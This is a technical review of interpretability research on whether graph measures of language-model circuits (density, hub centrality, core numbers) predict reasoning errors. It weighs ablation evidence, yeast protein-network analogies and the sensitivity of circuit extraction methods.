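In this experiment, the total number of active features mainly reflects the number of tokens rather than how much the model is computing. Each transcoder allows at most 128 active features per token, and the model has 32 layers, so each token adds up to 4,096. On GSM8K the totals range from about 0.5 to 2 million, which corresponds to roughly 120 to 490 tokens of problem and working.

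The total number of active features, which is nearly a count of tokens, separates right from wrong steps better than density does. In a conference poster on the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues give effect sizes for five of the graph numbers on GSM8K. An effect size here is the difference between the averages for right and wrong steps, measured in standard deviations. The total number of active features has the largest, at 0.855, compared with 0.600 for density. If both distributions were bell-shaped with equal spread, an effect size of 0.855 would give an AUROC of about 73 on its own. The full classifier scored 70.2, and a simpler one that used the same numbers scored 73.8. On GSM8K, the length of the text so far could therefore account for nearly all of the result.

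Length could predict errors because long problems tend to be harder, and because the opening step of a solution often just restates the question, which the judge was instructed to mark as correct. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* notes that incorrect chains are typically longer, and the position of a step was among the most important inputs to its classifier. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) summarises the connections within each attention head by a few percentiles, partly because a separate value for every edge would make its detector depend on sentence length.

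Zhao and colleagues also built the graph at the last token before a step, when the model had not yet written any of it. On GSM8K the classifier did as well with this graph as with the later one, at 70.3 against 70.2. The signal on GSM8K could therefore come from a plan that is already mistaken, or from the difficulty of the problem, rather than from a calculation going wrong during the step.

The arithmetic result is harder to explain away. The score was 86.0 with the early graph and 92.5 with the later one, so the later graph contains extra information about the step. The classifier also kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues examined expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, so the number of operators can't be the whole explanation. A stricter test would compare steps at the same position in chains of similar length.

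### The same design applied to code

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, treated each line of a program as a step. Zheng Zhao, the first author of the chain-of-thought study, is also a lead author of this one, so it extends the earlier work but is not an independent replication. Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, wrote solutions to simple programming tasks in three languages. The study used nearly the same graph measures as before, and density is again the only one of this report's four among them.

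| Language | Lines | Wrong lines | Graph classifier | Best alternative | Trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,447 | 18.4% | 79.9 | 51.4 | 53.2 and 55.4 |
| Java | 3,126 | 38.3% | 68.1 | 57.5 | 58.7 and 62.2 |
| C++ | 3,423 | 33.2% | 72.2 | 59.1 | 57.1 and 59.3 |

None of the alternatives in this comparison involved training on the task. He and colleagues also did not remove groups of numbers one at a time, so their results do not show what topology contributes.

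The labels create a more serious problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned them under instructions to mark the first line that violates the task's requirements, and every line after it, as wrong. Later lines are therefore labelled wrong more often, whatever is happening inside the model being studied. Suppose all programs have ten lines, a third of them contain a mistake, and the first mistake is equally likely to be on any line. About 18% of lines then count as wrong, as in the Python data, and ranking lines by line number alone gives an AUROC of 68. This is well above every alternative that He and colleagues tried on Python. The classifier's inputs include the number of active features, which is a good indicator of how far into the program a line is.

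He and colleagues found that the classifier's AUROC rose with program length, from about 80 at 10 lines to nearly 92 at 30, which they attribute to the richer internal activity in longer programs. But longer programs are also more likely to contain a mistake. In the ten-line example, if every program contained a mistake, the AUROC for predicting errors from line number would rise from 68 to 83. Including line number among the methods compared with the classifier would show how much the graphs add.

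### Does a sparse graph mean that information flow broke down?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that "a sparse, fragmented graph" may indicate a breakdown in information flow, and that a long path from the prompt to the output may mean the model is not following its instructions. The results provide little support for these interpretations.

On GSM8K, the graphs have densities from about 0.20 to 0.32, and the maximum for a directed graph without cycles is 0.5, so they are not sparse. The smallest have around 1,750 features after pruning, so even at a density of 0.20 the average node has some 700 neighbours. The graphs are also unlikely to be fragmented, because pruning keeps nodes for their influence on the output, and a node can influence the output only if a path connects them. The hypothesis requires wrong steps to have sparser graphs than right ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the two density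 distributions as clearly distinct, but they do not discuss whether the wrong steps are the sparser ones.

Density in these graphs may mostly reflect which layers and tokens the features occupy. Edges run only to later layers and never to earlier tokens. If the features are spread evenly over 32 layers but all belong to a single token, the maximum density is 31/64, or about 0.48. If they are also spread evenly over many tokens, only about half of those edges are possible, and the maximum is about 0.24. The measured values are around 0.24. A difference of a few hundredths could therefore arise because the retained features cluster at a few tokens in some steps and spread over many in others, even if no connection is missing.

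Poor transfer between tasks is further evidence against a general sign of broken information flow. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on GSM8K, below the best confidence measure. Training on Boolean problems and testing on GSM8K gave 44.4, and the reverse gave 45.8. Both are worse than guessing, so some patterns that indicated errors on one task slightly indicated correct answers on the other. Transfer between Boolean problems and arithmetic was better, at 61.6 and 69.6, perhaps because both use nested expressions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each type of task has its own signs of error. Transfer between programming languages lowered the classifier's score by between 6 and 27 points, though He and colleagues describe this transfer as robust.

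### Interventions on single features

Both teams also corrected mistakes by changing the model's activity, which they see as evidence that the graphs reveal causes. In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9, then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important inputs pointed to unusually high feature activity in a late layer, which Zhao and colleagues traced to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In a second case, they strengthened a multiplication feature and the model handled a minus sign correctly.

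He and colleagues report a similar repair of a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the search range. The model had set the upper limit to the midpoint, which can make the program loop forever. After the researchers switched off one feature in the middle layers, the model correctly set the limit to one below the midpoint.

These examples show that the chosen features affected the output, but not that density or betweenness did, because nobody changed a graph's shape while keeping the meaning of its features the same. The researchers chose the features for what they represent, and switching off a multiplication feature would probably make multiplication less likely in correct steps too. Neither study reports how often such repairs succeed or the effect of switching off other, equally active features.

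### Later studies in 2026

The clearest support for the idea that errors have sparser graphs comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents found by a search. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from Llama-3 8B Instruct on each of three sets of questions. They merged the features at each token into a single node. Correct answers had denser graphs with longer chains of influence. The graphs of wrong answers had a higher maximum PageRank, which Guo and colleagues interpret as too much reliance on a single hub. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-3 8B.

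Two of these differences could again come from length. PageRank scores add up to 1 over all nodes, so the highest score tends to fall as a graph grows, and a larger graph can contain longer chains. Length is less likely to explain the difference in density, since larger graphs are usually sparser. Comparing answers with equal numbers of tokens would show whether length is responsible. A classifier built on these graphs was on average 11.5 points more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right, but it used details of individual nodes and edges as well as the summary measures.

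Guo and colleagues also tried to improve the model's answers by strengthening attention within the question and weakening early attention to the retrieved documents. This raised accuracy on 667 questions from 56.5% to 61.6%. The result is useful evidence about where the model should attend, but it does not test density or hubs, because the intervention targeted neither.

Researchers also interpret graph measures differently. He et al. expect sound code to show a strong hub that tracks the program's state, and errors to lack one, whereas Guo et al. associate hubs with errors. Zhao et al. treat a long shortest path as a possible sign that the model is ignoring the prompt, while Guo et al. treat a long longest path as a sign of deeper reasoning. These two path measures are different, so both interpretations could be right, but a classifier can use either measure even if both interpretations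 are wrong.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 correct answers with 100 hallucinated ones from a model that answers questions about images. The average path length was almost the same, at 3.14 nodes for correct answers and 3.13 for hallucinated ones. Hallucinated answers relied slightly more on their single most active feature. A classifier using five such measures reached an AUROC of 68, compared with 55 for random guessing in the same small sample.

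*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found direct evidence against a breakdown in information flow on one task. It studied diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many positions over several rounds. The model had to follow a chain of facts in the prompt, and the study estimated how much each fact contributed to the answer. These estimates identified the right chain about as well when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, so the model apparently had the relevant information even when it made a mistake.

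Graph shape may not distinguish one kind of failure from another. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the attribution graphs of 23 failures on standard tests of coding, mathematics and following instructions, and found that no single structural dimension cleanly separated them into groups. The sample is small, and because it contains no correct answers, it can't show whether graph shape distinguishes errors from correct answers.

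The best-controlled test of what a graph measure adds uses a different kind of graph, with tokens as nodes and attention between them as edges. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, took four existing methods for spotting wrong steps in mathematical solutions and added curvature, a number that compares the attention on an edge with the attention on neighbouring edges. They kept the training and test data the same and also tried simpler attention statistics, such as how spread out the attention is. The score combines accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions, with a maximum of 1:

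| Method | Original | With simple statistics | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic classifier on spectral statistics | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.347 |
| Linear classifier on activity | 0.183 | 0.185 | 0.191 |
| Small neural network on activity | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.304 |
| ReProbe, which uses every token of a step | 0.293 | 0.310 | 0.347 |

Curvature gave the highest average in every row, but the gain for the small neural network was not statistically significant. For ReProbe, simple statistics gave about a third of the improvement. The significance tests compare curvature only with the original methods, so they don't show whether its lead over the simple statistics is reliable. Kim and colleagues had hoped curvature would reveal bottlenecks, but they point out that its sign depends partly on the number of neighbouring edges, so a negative value alone is not evidence of a bottleneck or an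 error.

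## Removing nodes to test claims about hubs, redundancy and robustness

Correlations and classifiers do not show whether a circuit's shape affects how the model works. But researchers can test three of the usual interpretations of graph measures by ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output, and measuring the effect. If hubs matter most, removing a hub should do more damage than removing another node. If dense circuits contain redundant components, losing a node should harm them less than it harms sparse circuits. If a high core number makes a circuit robust, circuits with high core numbers should keep working as more nodes are removed.

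In language models, researchers have tested the claim about redundancy more directly than those about hubs and robustness. Removing several components together has shown that models probably contain backup components, but not that denser circuits contain more of them. Researchers have also removed nodes with high centrality, but without the controls needed to test the claim about hubs. Yao and colleagues found that models forget more about concepts whose circuits have high k-core numbers, but this is a correlation, not the result of a removal test.

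### Matching a hub with a fair comparison

If removing the most central node of a circuit makes the model's performance collapse, this is weak evidence about hubs, because the node probably differs from the others in more than its centrality. It may be in an early layer, where a change can affect many later components. It probably has many neighbours, and their number alone may explain the collapse. Its edges also probably have high EAP-IG scores, because extraction keeps high-scoring edges, and a node with many of them ends up well connected. These scores estimate the damage from patching, so the collapse may only confirm that the estimates work.

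A fair test would therefore pair each central node with a less central one from the same layer that has about the same number of neighbours and total score. If removing the central node of each pair usually does more damage, centrality helps predict damage beyond what those three properties predict. The toy circuit is too small for this test because no other node has as many neighbours as M. In larger circuits with few good pairs, one could predict the damage from layer, number of neighbours and score, and check whether adding centrality improves the prediction.

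### Hubs in yeast

Biologists tested whether hubs matter more than other nodes long before anyone applied the idea to circuits. In *Lethality and centrality in protein networks*, Jeong, Mason and colleagues (2001) drew a graph of 1,870 yeast proteins linked by 2,240 physical interactions. They compared each protein's number of links with whether yeast survives without it. About 21% of the proteins with five or fewer links were essential for survival, compared with about 62% of those with more than 15. The second group contained only about a dozen proteins, but among proteins with 6 to 15 links, the share also tended to rise with the number of links.

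Jeong and colleagues explained this by the position of hubs in the network. In simulations, removing random proteins left the network's overall shape intact, while removing the most connected ones quickly lengthened the paths between the rest. Hubs therefore matter to the network's structure and often to the cell, but neither fact shows that they matter to the cell because of their role in that structure.

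He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose that a small share α of all interactions are indispensable and that they are scattered at random. Suppose also that a protein can be essential for unrelated reasons, with probability β. A protein with k interactions is then essential with probability

P = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ(1 − β)

With He and Zhang's estimates of 2.9% for α and 12.6% for β, the probability is 15% for a protein with one interaction and 35% for a protein with ten. These probabilities fit the yeast data well up to ten interactions, beyond which there are few proteins to compare. On this account, hubs are more likely to be essential because they have more chances to take part in an indispensable interaction, not because they have a special role in holding the network together.

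Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, tested whether hubs tend to be essential because they keep the network connected. In six versions of the yeast network, they removed all the essential proteins and compared the result with removing equally many non-essential proteins that had the same numbers of links. In one version, the largest connected piece contained 52.1% of the proteins after the essential ones were removed and 52.5% after the matched ones were removed. Removing the essential proteins did not break up any of the six networks clearly more than removing the matched ones.

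Zotenko and colleagues also asked whether centrality predicts essentiality beyond what the number of links predicts. Eigenvector centrality had rank correlations with essentiality of up to 0.24. After they controlled for the number of links, the highest correlation was 0.107, and in one network no correlation remained.

He and Zhang's model, which assumes that indispensable interactions are scattered at random, failed a different test. It predicts that two proteins that do not interact are essential independently of each other, even if they share partners. One network had 1,849 pairs of non-interacting proteins with at least three partners in common. In 1,135 of these pairs, both proteins were essential or both were not, whereas the model predicted at most 945 such pairs. This suggests that essentiality is a property of groups of proteins.

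Zotenko and colleagues concluded that most essential hubs are essential because they belong to dense groups of proteins that do an indispensable job together, such as making ribosomes. Depending on the network, 76 to 85% of hubs inside such groups were essential, compared with 13 to 35% of hubs outside them. Part of this gap arises because the method selected groups rich in essential proteins. But the gap was smaller when the researchers reassigned the "essential" labels at random among proteins with similar numbers of links and ran the same selection. In one network, 67% of hubs inside the groups and 43% of those outside were then labelled essential, compared with 80% and 26% with the real labels.

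The evidence on more complex centrality measures is mixed. *Subgraph Centrality in Complex Networks* (2005) found that subgraph centrality, a relative of eigenvector centrality based on walks that return to their starting point, ranked a larger number of essential proteins near the top than counting links did. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* (2006), a review, found no compelling evidence that any complex measure did better than counting links. Zotenko and colleagues compared the most central proteins by five measures, including eigenvector and subgraph centrality, and found that counting links identified the largest number of essential proteins in five of the six networks.

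Part of the correlation between links and essentiality in yeast may come from how the networks were built. Biologists study essential proteins more than others, so databases may list more interactions for them. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole correlation, which was weak in the smallest network, from a single systematic screen, but present in another network from large-scale experiments. The corresponding bias is stronger in a component circuit, where the extraction method keeps edges because they seem important.

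### Hubs in a model of single cells

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) repeats the inference from the yeast work. It studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells, with genes in place of words. Kendiukhov used a trained dictionary to split the model's activity into features, then switched off each of the 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5, one at a time, and measured how the features in layers 6, 11 and 17 changed in 20 cells. Kendiukhov drew an edge between two features if switching off the earlier one changed the later one by more than half a standard deviation and did so consistently.

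The resulting map has 1,393,850 edges. The average feature has 343 edges, but 72 features (1.8%) have more than 1,000. A feature associated with reducing gene activity has the most, at 2,138, followed by one associated with a stage of cell division, at 2,098.

Kendiukhov suggests that these hubs are major bottlenecks through which information must flow, but the edge counts do not show this. In total, 32,044 edges start at the top 20 features, and between 1,000 and 1,327 start at each of the other 52 hubs. All 72 hubs together account for about 6 to 7% of the edges, well above their 1.8% share of the features, but more than 90% of the edges start at other features.

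An earlier study by the same researcher traced only 30 features, chosen because they had clear biological labels. It found 52,116 edges, or 1,737 per feature, about five times the average in the full map. Most of this gap arises because the earlier study measured 12 later layers instead of three. Per measured layer, it found an average of 145 edges per feature, compared with 114 in the full map. It also used ten times as many cells, which makes edges easier to detect, so the remaining difference may not mean that well-labelled features are unusually well connected.

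In the full map, eight of the top 20 hubs (40%) have no biological label, so the earlier study, which chose features by label, could not have selected them. The hubs are about as well labelled as features overall, 46% of which have no label.

Each edge in this map comes from an ablation, so Kendiukhov did switch off the hubs. But a hub here is defined as a feature whose removal changes many later features, and the study did not test whether removing one also damages Geneformer's predictions more than removing a matched feature with few edges. Kendiukhov suggests only that the model "may be unexpectedly fragile" to the loss of its hubs, and cites the original yeast result as a parallel. A feature with 50 edges could matter far more to the output than a hub that changes a thousand later features slightly. Features that are active in more cells, or more strongly active, may also have more edges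 simply because switching them off is a larger change, so a fair comparison would need to match features for activity as well.

### Muting highly ranked nodes in language models

For language models, *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the necessary test. It starts from attribution graphs for each token of a model's answer, merges these into one graph per answer, and then merges the answer graphs into one graph per dataset. Each node stands for a kind of token at one layer, such as the full stop at layer 25. The paper ranks nodes by number of incoming edges and by PageRank, a relative of eigenvector centrality. Before computing PageRank, it reverses the edges into the output so that nodes feeding the output directly receive high scores.

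Dai and colleagues muted a node by setting the model's activity to zero wherever the node's token occurred at the node's layer. A second model then judged whether the answer still had the same meaning. Muting the ten nodes with the highest PageRank, one at a time, changed more answers on average than muting the next ten. The table also gives each group's average layer, calculated from the nodes they list.

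| Model | Answers changed, ranks 1–10 | Answers changed, ranks 11–20 | Average layer, ranks 1–10 | Average layer, ranks 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% | 25.8 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% | 26.6 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 25% | 30.9 | 30.5 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that PageRank effectively identifies important nodes, but the layers the nodes come from could plausibly explain the result instead. The first ten nodes are in later layers than the next ten, and in a separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, muting the full stop changed more answers in the upper layers. In Llama, where the two groups come from almost the same layers, removing either group does almost the same damage.

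The size of the intervention also differs between nodes, because muting a common token changes the model's activity at more positions than muting a rare one. Spaces, full stops and "the" dominate the rankings, and they occur many times in almost every answer. The most damaging node in Qwen3-0.6B was the space at layer 27, the last layer, which changed 97% of answers when muted. Zeroing every space just before the output would probably do serious harm whatever the node's PageRank. Without a comparison with random nodes from the same layer and of similar frequency, the experiment does not show that centrality matters.

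When the researchers muted "the" at layer 20, the model switched from English to Chinese partway through an answer about body systems. Muting the full stop at layer 25 corrected its answer to a sum about crayons from 19 to 17. Muting "the" at layer 27 sent another answer into an endless loop. These cases confirm that the muted nodes affected the output. But counting changed answers is a crude measure of importance, because a corrected mistake and an endless loop each count as one change.

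### Why an extracted circuit can omit its own backups

Even a well-matched ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because later components may make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another compensated. It also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the most likely token. If they lower it less after an earlier component is removed, this also hides some of the damage. The effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours the development of backups.

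Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. If removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have supplied the missing 1.5, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this effect for individual heads on general training text rather than on a single task. Self-repair occurred in many of the later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied between heads.

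Self-repair is a problem for density because an extracted circuit can omit the components that do the repairing. EAP-IG estimates the effect of changing one edge while the rest of the model runs normally. If a backup contributes little while the main component works, its edges get scores near zero and fall below the cut-off. The faithfulness test won't reveal the omission, because the circuit includes the main component, which works without its backup.

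Suppose the toy circuit has a fourth head, D, that takes its input from I and passes the answer to M only if A, B and C have all failed. D does nothing in normal operation, so the extracted circuit omits it and still has six nodes, seven edges and a density of 0.467. Including D would give seven nodes and nine edges, for a density of 9/21, or 0.429. The backup makes the model more redundant, but the measured density stays the same if D is omitted and falls if D is included.

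Researchers can detect such backups by removing several components together. If two components can replace each other, removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Chen and colleagues used this idea on pairs when they tested OR edges in GPT-2 small, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so researchers need a way to choose which groups to remove.

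Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a graph to choose a group of heads in GPT-2 small. Wang linked two heads if their weights suggested that one could pass information to the other, then divided the graph into groups with many links inside them. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what followed last time.

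To test whether the whole group was responsible for copying, Wang gave the model the same block of 128 random tokens twice in a row. The model predicts the second block much better than the first, and the size of this improvement measures how well it copies. Wang then froze the output of all 30 heads at its average value, which removed 94.7% of the improvement. Freezing random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, so neither the number of heads nor their layers explains the result. Similar tests gave the same result in other models, up to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia.

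Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8% of the improvement. Wang infers that the other 25 heads, which have almost no effect individually, contain redundant machinery. This is plausible, but if each of the 25 heads contributed 1.4 percentage points, they would also seem unimportant individually, and together they would account for the remaining 34 points without any redundancy. Freezing those 25 heads but not the induction heads could distinguish these explanations. Copying should barely get worse if the 25 heads are pure backups, but should get worse by about a third if each contributes a little.

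Wang's comparison is the best controlled of these experiments, although it tests a group rather than a hub and does not match the heads for number of neighbours or EAP-IG score. Its result also fits the yeast debate, where membership of an essential group explained more than position in the whole network.

The tests on Geneformer also removed features together, but their results are harder to read as redundancy. Kendiukhov had earlier tested 20 pairs of features with related biological labels, and in the new study tested eight triples. Let d_A be the effect of removing A on a later feature, and d_ABC the effect of removing all three. The redundancy ratio is

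R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

The ratio averaged 0.59 for triples from the same biological process, while the median of the corresponding ratio for pairs was 0.74. In 5,000 measurements on the triples, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects 94.1% of the time and larger only seven times. Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy that deepens as more features are removed together, and takes the rarity of larger joint effects as evidence that the features do not work like a logical AND.

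If components can replace each other, as in the OR version of the toy circuit, we would expect removing them together to have a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. In the AND version, removing any one head does all the damage, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum is low, at 1/3.

Two other arrangements can lower the ratio. Each triple had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. If the first feeds the second and the second feeds the third, removing the first may already deactivate the others, so removing them as well adds little. The ratio also falls when features have effects in opposite directions. If the separate effects are +4, −4 and +1 and simply add up, the joint effect is 1 and the ratio is 1/9, even though no feature can replace another. The experiments show that the features' effects overlap or interact, but only the seven larger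 joint effects seem to come from features backing each other up.

### Deep cores can collapse

Damage to a network's core differs from damage to what the network does. In a ring of 100 nodes, each node has two neighbours and a core number of 2. Cutting one edge turns the ring into a chain and lowers every core number to 1, but every node can still reach every other. *K-Core Minimization* (Medya, Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives a less obvious example, a graph of ten nodes that all belong to a 3-core. Cutting one edge empties the 3-core, while cutting a different edge leaves four nodes in it.

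Both collapses happen through peeling, because each node that drops out of the core can take neighbours with it. *Measuring and Improving the Core Resilience of Networks* (Laishram, Sarıyüce and colleagues, 2018) measures resilience to this kind of damage by removing some edges or nodes at random and checking how well the ranking of the top nodes by core number survives. The paper also introduces Core Strength, a quicker estimate for single nodes. It counts the neighbours whose core number is at least as high as the node's own, subtracts the node's core number and adds 1. In the toy circuit, M has three such neighbours and a core number of 2, so its Core Strength is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

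Core Strength was meant to be the smallest number of a node's edges that must be cut to lower its core number. Hossain, Soundarajan and Sarıyüce (2023), in *Quantifying Node-based Core Resilience*, showed that it can be too high because it ignores how cutting an edge can lower the core numbers of neighbours, which can in turn lower the node's own. They took nodes with a Core Strength of at least 2 from the innermost cores of real networks and cut one edge at a time. A single cut lowered the node's core number about 10% of the time.

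Laishram and colleagues made cores more resilient to the loss of nodes by adding edges in well-chosen places. Resilience improved by 19.7% on average, against 3% for the best alternative method. So two networks with the same core numbers can differ in how easily those numbers fall, and we cannot tell from the mean core number alone which is more stable. This matters for circuits because errors in the estimated edge scores may add or remove a few edges near the cut-off.

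Even a stable core would not guarantee a working circuit, and losing the core does not always break one. If we remove A from the toy circuit, four of the five remaining nodes still have a core number of 2, but the output is already lost if M needs all three heads. If the heads are interchangeable, the circuit still works after we also remove B, even though this lowers every core number to 1.

To test the claim about robustness in a language model, one could take circuits with equal numbers of nodes and edges but different mean core numbers, remove random nodes a few at a time, and compare how quickly performance falls. The mean core number can vary by up to a factor of two at a fixed size and density, so suitable circuits may exist among the 500 that Yao and colleagues extracted. One would have to remove the nodes from the full model as well as from the isolated circuit, because extraction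 may have left out some of the model's backups.

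## How extraction choices and random baselines change the result

A circuit's density or core number depends on both the model and how researchers extracted the circuit. They choose the prompts, the method for scoring edges and when to stop removing edges, and different choices can produce different graphs for the same behaviour. Before interpreting a value, we need to know how much it varies with these choices and what value a comparable random graph would have.

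### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for a single copying task. The model is given five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and must predict the sixth. The researchers used words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a control mixture in which common words appeared more often. They made three separate sets of prompts for each of the five conditions, then extracted a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

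The extraction method was ACDC, a greedy search that works backwards through the graph. It removes an edge if giving that edge its corrupted value changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. The table shows the average circuit for each model. The node and neighbour counts are estimates from the reported edge counts and densities.

| Model | Edges | Nodes (estimate) | Neighbours per node (estimate) | Directed density |
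|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 409 | 53 | 16 | 0.150 |
| Pythia-160m | 1,407 | 134 | 21 | 0.079 |
| Pythia-410m | 3,581 | 296 | 24 | 0.041 |
| Pythia-1b | 915 | 119 | 15 | 0.065 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,277 | 252 | 18 | 0.036 |

The model a circuit came from explained 93% of the variation in density, and word frequency had no significant effect. Circuits in Pythia-70m are about four times as dense as those in Pythia-1.4b, mainly because they contain fewer components. A typical component has about as many neighbours in both models, so the difference in density is not evidence that the smaller model's circuits are more redundant.

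The lack of a significant frequency effect is weaker evidence, because each model had only three circuits per condition. In Pythia-410m, circuits averaged 3,976 edges for the rarest words and 3,296 for the most common, so word frequency could have a modest effect on circuit size.

Density and path length are closely linked in the same data. Strang and colleagues proved that the average path length is at least 2 minus the undirected density, which here is twice the directed density. A circuit reaches this minimum when no two nodes are more than two steps apart, and the predictions below use it.

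| Model | Path length predicted from density | Measured path length |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| Pythia-160m | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| Pythia-410m | 1.92 | 2.02 |
| Pythia-1b | 1.87 | 2.12 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.93 | 2.22 |

In Pythia-70m, path length adds almost no information beyond density. In the two largest models, enough pairs of nodes are three or more steps apart for the arrangement of the edges to matter, so global efficiency is more likely to add information there than in the small models.

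Pooling circuits from different models can create correlations that don't exist within any of them. Across all 75 circuits, the share of a model's edges that a circuit used correlated at 0.96 with the share of its edges common to all conditions, but the average correlation within single models was 0.01. Pooled correlations reversed or disappeared within models for 47 of the 80 pairs of structural and functional measures the researchers checked. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by computing correlations separately for each model.

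### Different circuits that work equally well

Researchers often compare the edges of two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. The index averaged 0.80 in Pythia-70m but only 0.39 in Pythia-1.4b for pairs of circuits extracted from the same model with different prompts from the same frequency band. It was 0.013 to 0.032 lower when the prompts came from different bands.

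The researchers then tested the core, the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions, by giving every other edge its corrupted value. The core alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m but only 14% in Pythia-1.4b. Edges that appeared in just one condition preserved none of that accuracy on their own. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in the four larger models.

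We would expect this if the models have several interchangeable routes, because a small change in the prompts can change which one the greedy search keeps. When circuits keep different routes, the edges they all share leave out those routes, even though each circuit needs one of them. The shared edges can therefore be too few to do the task even when each circuit works well.

Adding a circuit's non-core edges to the core improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97% as much as on the condition they came from, depending on the model. Adding the same number of random edges improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. If the differences between circuits reflected different mechanisms, each circuit's added edges should have helped mainly with its own kind of words. The paper describes these edges as unique to one condition, but the gains are as large as the whole gap between the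 core and the full circuit, so the added sets probably included all of the circuit's edges outside the core.

A separate experiment showed that these tests can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six models, the average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

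The number of edges was much more stable than the edges themselves. Across the three prompt sets for each condition, the standard deviation of the edge count was 1–7% of the mean. Summary measures such as density may therefore be fairly reproducible even when the circuits overlap little, if the method and threshold stay the same. But a reproducible density could reflect a consistent extraction procedure as much as a consistent mechanism.

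The same paper cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who exhaustively searched small networks trained on Boolean functions. They found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and the number grew quickly with network size. In such cases there is no single correct circuit, and therefore no single correct value for its density.

### How prompts, methods and thresholds change a circuit

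Moving the threshold in the copying experiment one step up or down changed the number of edges by a factor of about 2 to 3. The conclusions about function barely changed: the share of the benefit that transferred between conditions moved by at most 5.5 percentage points. If the nodes stayed the same, density would also change by a factor of about 2 to 3, so a density difference of that size between two studies could come entirely from their different thresholds.

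The extraction method can matter as much. When the researchers kept the same number of edges with EAP-IG as with ACDC, the two sets of edges had a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60. In the four larger models, these EAP-IG circuits kept 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC. In Pythia-1.4b, EAP-IG needed five times as many edges to keep half of the model's accuracy. That many edges would give a directed density of 0.068 if they were spread over all 410 nodes in the model's graph, and a higher density over fewer nodes. The ACDC circuits had a density of 0.036.

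The choice of test also affects how good a circuit appears. A strict test gives corrupted values to every edge outside the circuit, while a more lenient one keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. For the shared core in Pythia-1.4b, switching from the strict test to the lenient one raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Removing edges until performance falls to, say, 70% could therefore leave a much smaller circuit under the lenient test.

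Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the model. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, partly because EAP-IG chose many of the same MLP blocks for every task. In two Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits.

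Density can also become meaningless in such circuits. Li and Subramani chose nodes and then included every edge the model has between them. Only heads in the same layer have no edge between them, so a circuit made entirely of MLP blocks would have the maximum density whatever the task.

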